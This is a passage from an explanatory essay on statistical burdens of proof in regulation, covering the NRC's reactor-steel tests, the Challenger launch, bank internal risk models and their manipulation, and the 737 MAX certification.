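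The NRC deliberately chose the 1 percent level. Its older practice allowed two standard deviations, or about 2.5 percent. At that level, a weld with a 30 °F error and three measurements would pass about half the time instead of 64 percent of the time. In its technical basis for the test, the NRC justified the change partly by the better evidence behind the new curve. It also noted that an operator whose steel fails has few options, all of them expensive or slow. Both reasons are fair, but the NRC quantified only the risk of false alarms and described the risk of missing a real error in words. Its explanation doesn't show that, with three measurements, the test misses a 30 °F error more often than it catches one.

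The NRC also misinterprets the 1 percent. It says that when the test detects a difference, there is less than a 1 percent chance that the difference arose by chance alone. But 1 percent is how often a steel fails the test when the curve is right. The share of failures due to chance depends on how many steels really deviate from the curve. The NRC ran the test on 159 sets of surveillance data, and 11 failed. Chance alone should produce about 1.6 failures, so roughly one in seven of those failures was probably due to chance.

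The other nine or so need explaining, especially since researchers had used these data to fit the curve. The NRC suspected that the deviations do not follow a bell curve, perhaps because some measurements of the steel before irradiation were wrong. But a wrong starting measurement shifts every later result for that steel by the same amount, so it also violates the independence assumption. If errors common to all samples of one steel made up a third of the variance, a set of five measurements would fail about 6 percent of the time, close to the 6.9 percent that the NRC found. Extra measurements of the same steel would then help less than the √n in the formula implies. Only two sets failed the slope test for a widening gap, which fits the same explanation because a constant error does not change a slope.

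The slope test is weak when measurements are few. With three measurements, the slope must be almost 32 times its standard error before the steel fails, compared with about three times with eight measurements. Three points can meet that threshold only if they lie almost exactly on a straight line. Even if the gap grew by 100 °F between the lowest and highest doses, ordinary scatter would let the steel pass this test about 93 percent of the time (for doses evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale). The other two tests would catch many such steels, but an operator with three measurements learns very little from passing this one.

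### What each rule rewards

If the curve stands by default, an operator benefits from having few measurements. With two measurements it faces no test, and each measurement after the third shrinks the allowance. An operator that suspects its weld is worse than predicted has no reason to want more data. If operators must instead prove safety, those with sound welds benefit from more measurements, because their chance of passing rises from 36 percent with three measurements to 81 percent with eight. However, new measurements of old steel take years, and until they arrive nearly two-thirds of sound welds would fail.

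Whether the NRC's default is worth this drawback depends largely on how many steels deviate greatly from the curve. Suppose three measurements average 35 °F above the curve, just inside the allowance. That result is 13 times as likely if the curve is 30 °F too low as if it is correct. If the curve is that far off for only one steel in fifty, it is still probably right for this one, by odds of nearly four to one, but if it is that far off for one in ten, it is probably wrong here. The default is therefore reasonable if large deviations are rare, but the surplus of failures among the 159 sets is some evidence that they are more common than the NRC assumed.

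Distance from the limit matters too. The imaginary weld in the previous section met the new limit with 95 °F to spare, so a 30 °F error would not put it over, but the same error could put a weld 10 °F below the limit over it. The NRC applies the same test to both. It could have kept the lenient test for steels well below the limit and required proof of safety only near it, which would burden few operators. Requiring proof is also the better default for a new kind of system, because there is no fleet of similar systems to justify presuming it safe, and for a regulated party that decides how many measurements to take.

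### Beyond the range of the data: the Challenger launch

All of this assumes that the measurements come from roughly the conditions that matter. The NRC's *Regulatory Guidance on the Alternate Pressurized Thermal Shock Rule* (2018) warns operators to be careful near the edges of the data behind the trend curve. The highest dose in the data is about nine times the average and eight standard deviations above it, so a vessel can be inside the range and still have hardly any comparable samples.

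The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is a well-known case of extrapolation in which the burden of proof was disputed. Rubber O-rings in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets helped hold in hot gas, and cold rubber is slower to press into a gap. The forecast for launch time was 26 °F. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53 °F, and inspectors had found soot behind the rings from that flight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* recounts that, the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53 °F.

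The figure of 53 °F was the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Nobody had calculated that the rings would fail below it, so it was hard to defend. NASA managers objected that temperature could not explain the soot found behind a ring, because a flight at 75 °F had also left some. When asked to quantify his concern, the engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back. Another Thiokol engineer, Allan McDonald, testified to the Rogers Commission that NASA had found the advice unacceptable and told the company to reassess its data. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes, talked for about half an hour, and withdrew the advice over the objections of Boisjoly and at least one colleague. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster failed and everyone on board died.

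Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, told the Rogers Commission that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He could not prove it, and probably no one could have. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints did hold, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. One NASA manager had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so NASA's managers were not simply overruling the contractor. Thiokol's managers also had some evidence. In tests, rings had still sealed after engineers cut out pieces up to an eighth of an inch deep. Those tests were relevant to how much erosion a ring could survive, but the engineers worried mainly that a cold ring would move into place too late.

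The existing data supported a stronger case than anyone made that night. The Rogers Commission printed two plots of O-ring damage against temperature. One shows only the seven flights with damage, which took place between 53 and 75 °F. The coldest and the warmest of these each had two damaged rings, and the plot shows no visible trend. The other plot adds the flights without damage. Simonoff (1999), who lists all 23 flights, notes that nobody drew this plot before the launch. All 16 undamaged flights took place at 66 °F or warmer, and all four colder flights had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 0.4 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data, but the pattern is still clear. The undamaged flights are needed to estimate how often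 damage occurs on cold flights and on warm ones. The University of Waterloo uses the case to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed the 23 flights. They fitted logistic curves, which let a probability rise or fall with temperature while keeping it between 0 and 1, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 °F, the actual launch temperature, at 13 percent or more. Waiting until it was 60 °F would have reduced this to about 2 percent. Even 2 percent is a high risk of killing a crew, and the shuttle's record could not have ruled it out, since 23 flights without a loss leave a rate of up to 12 percent plausible.

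Those estimates are very uncertain. A logistic curve fitted to Simonoff's list gives each ring an 82 percent chance of damage at 31 °F, with a 95 percent interval from 16 to 99 percent. The interval assumes that the curve keeps its shape for 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Estimating the chance of catastrophe takes further assumptions about whether gas gets past the first ring and whether the second one holds. Still, even 16 percent is more than four times the damage rate on the flights at 66 °F or above, where four of 114 rings had damage. So the full record came close to meeting even the burden that fell on the engineers that night, at least for damage, though it could not prove that the joint would fail.

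If NASA had already required positive evidence of safety before any launch outside the tested range, Thiokol's engineers would only have had to point out that 26°F was below the tested minimum of 53°F. That rule would have required no statistics, though better statistics might also have helped. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident. Such a rule would sometimes delay a safe launch, and someone would have to decide which quantities define the range. Both issues are much easier to settle before a launch is pending.

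### Borrowing from other systems

Operators may have only three measurements of one steel, but they have measured many others. A common way to use those earlier measurements is through a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the new data arrive. Suppose earlier systems of some type failed in about 1 percent of trials, and an analyst expresses this as a prior with a mean of 1 percent (in the standard notation, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99). After 30 clean trials of a new system, the 95 percent bound on its failure rate is 2.3 percent, compared with 9.5 percent without the prior. The lower bound is the same as 129 clean trials would give alone, so the prior adds the equivalent of 99 clean trials that nobody ran on this system.

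Whether that is legitimate depends on whether the new system resembles the old ones, and thirty clean trials say little about that. A more careful method, partial pooling, first estimates how much systems differ from one another and then borrows less if they differ a lot. For the average deviation of a steel from the trend curve, it multiplies the observed average by a weight:

weight = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

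Here τ² is the variance of the true deviations across steels, and s² is the variance of repeated measurements of the same steel. When n is small or the steels are similar, the weight is close to zero and the estimate stays near the curve. As measurements accumulate, the weight approaches one.

A weld whose three measurements average 40 °F above the curve fails the mean-deviation test. A full correction would add 40 °F to the prediction, but the procedure the NRC accepts adds only the excess over the 35.5 °F allowance, or 4.5 °F. Partial pooling gives a correction between these. If differences between steels make up a third of the total variance, as in the explanation above for the surplus of failures, the measured deviation gets a weight of 0.6 and the correction is 24 °F. The NRC's procedure therefore applies the presumption in favour of the curve twice, first in deciding whether to correct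 the prediction and again in deciding by how much.

Large corrections warrant some caution. If the deviation comes from a bad measurement of the unirradiated steel, the samples may look worse than the vessel is, and adding 24 °F would be a mistake. The NRC has operators look for such errors before they adjust anything, by checking the original records, the chemical composition and whether technicians cut the notches in the right direction. Operators whose samples pass do not have to look, so an error that hides brittleness is less likely to be found than one that exaggerates it.

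τ² is hard to estimate from few systems. In an NRC study of failure rates for reactor components, some methods for deriving a prior from pooled records gave no valid answer for an appreciable number of data sets. A prior is also easy to adjust. An analyst who counts only the most reliable earlier systems as comparable can lower the bound without running any trials. The bound is therefore worth reporting both with and without the prior, so that readers can see how much the prior changes it.

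### Failures too rare to test for

Very low failure rates take too long to confirm by testing. By the rule for clean trials, a system would have to run for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

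They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system keeps working when one version fails. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, and do so independently, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the failures may not be independent. Showing independence to the required precision would mean observing how often the versions fail together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

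In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an assessor begins with no idea of a system's failure rate, treats all rates as equally plausible, and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a clean year, the chance of another clean year is one half. To be 99 percent sure that the next year will be clean, the assessor would need 99 clean years. Anyone much more confident than this must have had strong beliefs before the test began. Aviation authorities do approve such systems, based on design rules, redundancy and reviews of how the developer worked. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence valuable but doubted that anyone could convert it into a figure like one in a billion.

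Researchers have since responded with conservative Bayesian inference. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior in detail, so the assessor states one belief they can defend, for instance that they are 90 percent sure the software has no dangerous fault. The method then finds the least favourable result across all priors consistent with that belief. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) applies this method to software that may be free of faults. With the 90 percent belief, a clean year supports at least a 97 percent chance that the next year will also be clean, instead of a 50 percent chance.

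The method makes the assumption visible but does not remove the limit. After n hours without a failure, the same assessor can bound the failure rate at about 0.75/n with 95 percent confidence, a quarter of the ordinary 3/n. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would still take about 85,000 years. The gain also depends almost entirely on the starting belief. An assessor who is only 50 percent sure that the software is free of faults gets a bound of 2.9/n, almost the same as one who claims to know nothing. The people best placed to justify the higher figure are usually the developer's own engineers, who know how they built the system, but their employer benefits from that figure.

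## Limiting the choices of the party that recalculates

An assessor's starting belief is only one of the choices that can change a recalculated figure. Whoever recalculates also decides which data to include, which results to discard as faulty, what form the model takes, what period it covers, when to stop collecting data and when to submit the result. Reactor operators face several of these choices. The industry thought a steel sample that disagreed with the trend curve was probably bad, and when Entergy updated its dose estimates for Palisades, its own application deadline moved.

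The NRC limited the choices by writing the curve and the tests itself. Bank supervisors gave banks much more freedom. Because banks make thousands of loans and trade every day, researchers could measure how the banks used that freedom.

### How ordinary choices add up

Suppose a bank needs its supervisor's permission to keep making a certain type of loan if more than 2 percent of the borrowers default each year. It has 1,000 of these loans at any time. It recorded 32, 22, 18, 20, 25 and 19 defaults in the first six years and 14 in the first half of the seventh. The total is 150 defaults in 6,500 loan-years, or 2.31 percent, so the bank is over the limit. It then reviews its method and makes five changes, one after another.

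| Change | The bank's reason | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.31% |
| Start in year 2 | It tightened its lending rules after year 1 | 2.15% |
| Stop at the end of year 6 | Half a year may not be typical | 2.08% |
| Discard three defaults from year 5 | A computer failure delayed the payments, which arrived later | 2.02% |
| Add a subsidiary's 1,000 loans, with 14 defaults | The subsidiary lends to similar companies | 1.92% |
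| Give the industry average of 1.5% a weight of one fifth | Partial pooling steadies an estimate | 1.83% |

A supervisor could reasonably accept any of these reasons. No single change or pair of changes gets the bank under 2 percent, but 11 of the 32 possible combinations do. Ten of those 11 leave out the first year, which was the only really bad year and so is the bank's best evidence about the next bad year.

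The bank also gains from choosing when to submit. It can submit now, before the seventh year gets any worse. If the rule counted only the latest five years, the bank could instead have waited for the first year to drop out of the calculation.

### German company loans

The Basel accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must hold. Under the first, from 1988, a bank needed capital equal to 8 percent of an unsecured loan to a company, however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, kept a version of this flat charge but let banks with approved models estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year. A formula turned the estimate into a capital requirement. The estimate describes the borrower rather than the loan, so two banks that lend to the same company should produce about the same estimate.

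Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of large loans to test whether banks' risk estimates were lower when they determined capital requirements. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted internal models, and these accounted for about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years. Banks also reported estimates for portfolios awaiting approval, but these did not affect their capital requirements. The researchers could therefore compare two estimates for the same company in the same year, only one of which affected a bank's capital requirement. The estimate that did was 22 to 29 percent lower. Correcting the difference would raise the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

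They also compared 237,985 estimates with the defaults that followed. The capital figures in this table are percentages of the unsecured loan, and the last column gives the flat charge for comparison.

| Loans, sorted by estimated risk | Actual defaults ÷ estimate | Capital, from the estimate | Capital, from actual defaults | Flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 8 |
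| Second quarter | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Riskiest quarter | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 8 |

By this calculation the banks needed another €34.7 billion, 76 percent more than the rules required for these loans. Honest errors would produce part of the pattern, because sorting loans by estimated risk puts those with accidentally low estimates in the safest group. But they should also make the riskiest group look riskier than it was, and even in that group more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted. The period includes a recession, but the bias appears in every year up to 2012.

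Among loans under approved models, the banks underestimated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on those made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimates for existing customers when a portfolio won approval, where a sudden drop would have been easy to notice. So a bank can keep to an approved formula and still get more optimistic results from it. Some of the inputs are matters of judgment, such as the quality of a company's management, and a bank has little reason to record bad news that will raise its capital requirement.

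### Shared loans and trading losses

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' risk estimates on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured each estimate against the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank averaged 25 percent below the median and another 69 percent above it. Banks with a capital ratio one percentage point lower estimated default probabilities that were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, about a tenth of the typical estimate. The gap was larger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimate against.

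This design cannot show which bank was right, since the benchmark is the other banks' opinion. Disagreement also does not always reflect bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, found that nine large US banks disagreed widely about default probabilities, but that only a few were systematically high or low. Many of the nine did differ systematically in their estimates of the share of a loan they would lose after a default.

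The German and American results also differ on which loans show the most underreporting. Behn and colleagues expected it on safe loans, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital, and found it there. Plosser and Santos expected larger gaps on risky loans, because a bank must cut its estimate further on those to save the same amount, and they found that pattern. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns proportions and the second percentage points. But if the incentive to save capital can explain either pattern, finding one of them adds little evidence that the incentive is the cause.

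Trading losses allow a quicker test. A bank's value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value, so at any level of risk, its losses should exceed that value about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly records from 16 American, Canadian and European banks for 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54, close to the expected 0.63, but it was 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007 to 2009. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it exceeded its value-at-risk 1.17 more times during that quarter. This estimate allows for each bank's usual record and for market conditions that affected all of them.

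A weak bank might have a weak model rather than be deliberately underreporting its risk. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a regulatory line between four excess losses in a year and five. At five, a bank faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just under it. However, excess losses were so rare in calm years that most of the quarters near the line must come from the crisis, when the banks with five may have had worse models than the banks with four.

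Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that a bank's reported trading risk depends systematically on the simulation method, length of data history and holding period it chooses. They also found that banks with low equity choose less conservative methods.

### Selection or manipulation

This evidence does not prove that any bank deliberately lowered an estimate. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's default probability, and their estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 25 percent. The lowest of the five will on average be 29 percent too low. If the bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan, the register will contain only its estimate, and default probabilities will look underreported across the winning banks' loans. A low estimate makes a loan cheaper for the bank mainly when it also reduces the capital requirement, so this effect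 would appear where Behn and colleagues found their gap, and it could be about as large.

Behn and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose estimates determined capital, even to the same company in the same year. A bank winning customers through optimism should have charged them less, so the higher rates suggest that the banks knew about the risk. However, the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly observations. Rates also reflect how hard a customer can bargain. The researchers accept that unconscious selection may have played some part.

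Plosser and Santos tested for selection by looking only at the banks that arranged each loan, just after it was made. An arranger has fees and a customer relationship at stake, so it can't easily lend only to the borrowers it is optimistic about. The link between low capital and low estimates was even stronger in this group. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that those banks set prices using information they left out of their estimates.

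A supervisor who wants to punish a bank needs to know which explanation is right. A supervisor who only wants the bank to hold enough capital may not need to know, but should choose a remedy that works in either case. A penalty for dishonest reporting would not help if the explanation is selection.

### The London Whale

In early 2012 JPMorgan's chief investment office held a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press called the office's trader in London, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. The position eventually cost the bank about $6.2 billion.

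In January the office's value-at-risk rose enough to push the whole bank over its limit. JPMorgan temporarily raised the limit and, before the month ended, moved the office to a new model, which cut the measured risk roughly in half and ended the breach. The traders had not reduced the position, and they later enlarged it. Staff may have sincerely believed that the old model overstated the risk, but the bank replaced it just when its results required the bank to act.

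The new model also had errors in practice. A risk committee had approved it, but according to the magazine CFO, staff ran the calculation on spreadsheets that an internal review group found "error prone". Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) recounts that the bank's own report traced part of the problem to a formula that lowered the result. The formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to divide by their average, which halved the answer at that step. JPMorgan returned to the old model in May, and the office's reported risk for the first quarter nearly doubled.

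The mistake may well have been innocent, but the traders had little reason to look for an error that benefited them, and it went uncorrected for months.

### The case for internal models

A supervisor who abolished internal models because of this record would be left with the flat charge, which has errors of its own. In the German table, the flat 8 percent was closer than the banks' estimates to the charge implied by actual defaults for the three safer groups. It was much less accurate than the banks' estimates for the riskiest group, where actual defaults implied a charge of 14.3 percent and the banks' estimates gave 13.5.

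Such errors change how banks lend. Under a flat charge, a bank can replace a safe borrower with a risky one and collect more interest without holding extra capital. This criticism of the first Basel accord led to the second. Internal models also use what a bank learns about its customers, which no standard formula includes. In the German data, the approved models separated good borrowers from bad slightly better than models awaiting approval did, even though the approved models' estimates were too low overall. A supervisor could therefore keep a bank's ranking of its borrowers and correct the level of its estimates.

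Behn and colleagues doubt that the problem would disappear even if supervisors supplied the models, because banks would adapt their lending to whatever formula was in force by looking for customers whose risk it understates.

### Fixing the method and reporting every run

The most direct way to remove choices is to make the regulated party write them down before it sees the results. The bank in the invented example would have stated in year 0 which years and loans it would count, what qualifies as a faulty record, how it would calculate the estimate and on what date it would submit it. A rule could also let a new model take effect only after it has run beside the old one for six months, and never during a breach. JPMorgan would then have stayed in breach of its limit until it reduced the position or openly accepted the risk.

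Fixing the method in advance causes problems when something unexpected happens. Nobody in year 0 would have foreseen the computer failure, and counting three late payments as defaults makes the estimate worse. The rule can let the bank depart from its plan if it reports the result with and without the change. Delay is harder to avoid, because a waiting period holds back good models along with bad ones.

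German banks already had to use a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it, and then needed permission to change it. The bias still appeared in the new loans, so a fixed formula is not enough if the bank controls the inputs and chooses the cases. Behn and colleagues considered whether this rigidity caused the bias, since banks could not easily adapt an approved model to new conditions. They compared two versions of the rules and found that capital requirements matched losses less well under the version that gave banks more discretion. This is evidence against rigidity as the cause, but the sample was too small for most of the differences to be statistically significant.

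Requiring the company to report every run addresses choices that nobody fixed beforehand. A system that fails 5 percent of the time has about a 21 percent chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. If the company may run this 30-trial test five times and submit the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 70 percent. A regulator who sees all five results would know how many of the tests the system failed. In the loan example, a bank that had to publish all 32 estimates would have shown that 21 were over the limit.

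This remedy depends on a definition of what counts as a run. Engineers already test informally, and a company that must report every formal test has a reason to do more informal testing first. A long list of results also takes work to interpret, and many will come from abandoned drafts that provide little information about the system. Regulators can reduce the burden by naming a small set of variations that every applicant must report.

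### Margins, bans and the output floor

Other remedies leave the choices open but limit what a company can gain from them. The Basel rules have long required banks to add a margin to their estimates, and a larger one where the data are poorer. Calculating that margin gives the bank another choice, unless the regulator prescribes the formula, for example by comparing the upper confidence bound with the limit. After its first four changes, the bank in the example counts 115 defaults in 6,000 loan-years, an estimate of 1.92 percent. The 95 percent upper bound is about 2.2 percent, so the bank still fails. (The true bound is higher, because defaults cluster in bad years and are not independent.) Such a rule also discourages companies from discarding data, since a smaller sample widens the margin.

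A prescribed margin disadvantages safe companies with short records the most. A bank with 200 excellent loans must add a large margin because it has little data, even if none of the loans ever defaults, and this discourages new kinds of lending. Margins can also accumulate if each stage of a calculation adds its own.

Where defaults are very rare, regulators can forbid modelling. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the accords, stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses after default for large companies and other banks. It still lets them estimate how likely such borrowers are to default, subject to a minimum of 0.05 percent. That minimum would have corrected very little for the safest quarter of the German loans, which had an average estimate of 0.06 percent and an actual default rate of 0.53 percent. A ban stops banks from biasing the estimate, but the standard figure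 that replaces it may be just as wrong for a particular borrower, and the bank has less reason to collect better data.

The same revision introduced the output floor, under which a bank's total requirement from its internal models must be at least 72.5 percent of its total from the standard formulas. If the standard formulas set a flat charge of 8 percent, the floor is 5.8 percent. A bank that lent only to the safest quarter of the German borrowers would then need 5.8 percent instead of the 1.9 percent its own estimates imply. The higher figure is close to the 6.1 percent that actual defaults justified. But because the floor applies to the bank's total, it would not affect a bank that lent equal amounts to all four groups. That bank would need 6.5 percent by its own estimates, which is above the floor but below the 9.4 percent that actual defaults justified.

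The floor works whether low estimates come from manipulation, selection or bad luck, and the supervisor does not have to find the error. It disadvantages banks whose loans really are very safe. Once the floor applies to a bank, lending to safer companies no longer reduces its capital requirement, so the incentive to prefer riskier borrowers returns.

Governments have been slow to introduce the floor. Under a 2024 EU law, it began at 50 percent in January 2025, is 55 percent in 2026 and reaches 72.5 percent in 2030, with concessions for some loans lasting longer. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version to 1 January 2027, with the full level due in 2030. US regulators proposed in 2023 to end the use of internal models for loans, then began rewriting the proposal after banks objected. US law already had a stricter floor. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, large banks that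 use internal models have also had to calculate their capital requirement by the standard rules and meet whichever is higher.

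## Checking the recalculation independently

An output floor limits the harm from a low estimate, but someone still has to check the calculation to find out whether the estimate was low. Independent verification is a check of the recalculation by someone who is outside the regulated party's control and able to reach a different result. A company's own review group fails the first condition. An outside expert who sees only the finished report may fail the second, because companies seldom include much evidence against their own conclusions.

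### Five levels of checking

The table lists five ways to check a recalculation, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Check | What the checker needs | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The report | Gaps in the argument, claims that outrun the evidence | Anything the company left out |
| Redoing the arithmetic | The data and formulas | Faulty formulas, copying mistakes | Bad data, an unsuitable method |
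| Rerunning the model with other assumptions | The working model and someone who understands it | A result that depends on a few favourable choices | Errors in data that every version uses |
| Taking new measurements | The system itself, or fresh samples | Wrong, outdated or selected data | Dangers nobody thought to measure |
| Comparing predictions with outcomes | A record of past predictions, and time | Large errors from any cause | Rare harms, small errors |

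The invented bank in the previous section lowered its estimated default rate from 2.31 to 1.83 percent by changing its method five times. A supervisor who reads the bank's report can object to the missing first year, if the report mentions the omission. With the spreadsheet, the supervisor could also catch a faulty formula like JPMorgan's, but this bank's arithmetic is correct. With the working model, the supervisor can try every combination of the changes and see that most of them put the bank over its limit.

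None of this would reveal defaults that the bank never recorded. To find those, the supervisor has to read loan files. If 5 percent of the files contain an unrecorded default, a random sample of 30 has a 79 percent chance of including at least one. If 1 percent do, the chance is 26 percent. The supervisor can also wait a year and count the defaults. The bank's estimate implies about 18 among its 1,000 loans and the original method about 23, but such a count can easily vary by four or five by chance, so a single year would rarely show which estimate is more accurate.

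Comparing predictions with outcomes is the best check because it can expose an error that nobody suspected. It is also the slowest, and a harm as rare as a cracked reactor vessel never occurs often enough for the comparison to be useful. The weaker checks are still worth doing when outcomes are available, because a model with a faulty formula can predict well for a year by luck.

### How supervisors check bank models

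Supervisors can compare banks' models by asking many banks to apply them to the same borrowers. In 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk, but not on how risky each one was. If typical estimates gave a bank a capital ratio of 10 percent, its own estimates could have moved that ratio to 8 or 12 percent at the extremes, although 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point.

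The exercise shows a supervisor which banks to visit first, but not whose estimates are right, and it misses any error that the banks share. The German banks in the study by Behn and colleagues underestimated defaults as a group, so a comparison with their median would have cleared many of them. A bank that knows about the comparison can also move its estimates towards the median without learning anything about its borrowers.

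In 1996, the Basel Committee introduced a test that compares a bank's value-at-risk with its actual trading losses. If the value-at-risk is accurate, losses should exceed it on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times in 250 days. The supervisor counts these excess losses and sorts the bank into a green, yellow or red zone. In the original version, the bank's capital requirement was roughly its value-at-risk times a multiplier that rose with the count. The last two columns below assume that days are independent and that losses follow a bell curve.

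| Zone | Excess losses in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the model is right | Chance if value-at-risk is 12% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |

A value-at-risk that is 12 percent too low doubles the rate of excess losses, but the bank still stays in the green zone 44 percent of the time. The test is much better at detecting large errors. A bank that halved its value-at-risk would have about 31 excess losses a year and would have its fifth after about two months.

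Even with the multiplier, a bank can hold less capital by understating its value-at-risk. An honest bank would hold on average 3.05 times its true value-at-risk, allowing for the occasional unlucky year in the yellow zone. A bank whose figure is 12 percent too low would hold about 2.93 times the true value. A bank that halved its figure and landed in the red zone would face a multiplier of four but hold only twice the true value, about a third less than the honest bank. The deterrent comes from the supervisor's other powers. In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model is wrong and can order the bank to fix it or stop using it.

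Capital for loans is meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, so no supervisor can test it this way. The European Central Bank (ECB) instead sent inspectors to 65 banks for about 200 on-site investigations, as part of a targeted review of internal models that it began preparing in 2016. The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies and rated about 30 percent of them as serious, and the ECB published the results in April 2021. National supervisors had approved many of these models before the ECB took over supervision of the banks in 2014.

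The ECB allowed the banks to keep using the models once they had corrected the deficiencies. It said the review had raised the risk-weighted assets (loans and other holdings, each weighted for risk) covered by the investigated models by 12 percent, or €275 billion. At the basic requirement of 8 percent, this means €22 billion more capital. The banks' main capital ratio fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The increase is much smaller than the 76 percent shortfall that Behn and colleagues calculated for German company loans, but they compared estimates with actual defaults in a period that included a recession. The inspectors mainly checked whether models followed the rules and suited the banks' own data, and a model can pass both checks but still underestimate risk in the next recession.

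Banks pay for the ECB's supervision through annual fees, but they can't choose the inspectors or decline the visit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX also went through a long review before it carried passengers. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. At first MCAS acted only at high speed and only when two different kinds of sensor detected a steep manoeuvre, and it moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

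In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The system could then move the tail repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, based on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both accidents, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification in 2019. It concluded that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function and had not fully updated its safety assessment as the design changed. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the larger tail movement, but that key certification engineers did not. Redoing Boeing's arithmetic would not have helped those engineers,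 because they were reviewing an outdated design.

Testing other assumptions might have exposed the danger in Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. Boeing had assumed that if the tail stabilizer moved without a command from the pilots, they would recognize the fault and correct it within seconds, and had tested this in a simulator by triggering the movement. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause the movement and would also set off several alarms at once. The crews of both aircraft had to deal with those alarms while the nose was dropping.

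The FAA had left much of the review to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. According to the inspector general, the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the certification plans by late 2016, and an office of about 40 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 of these employees. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did this work perceived potential undue pressure.

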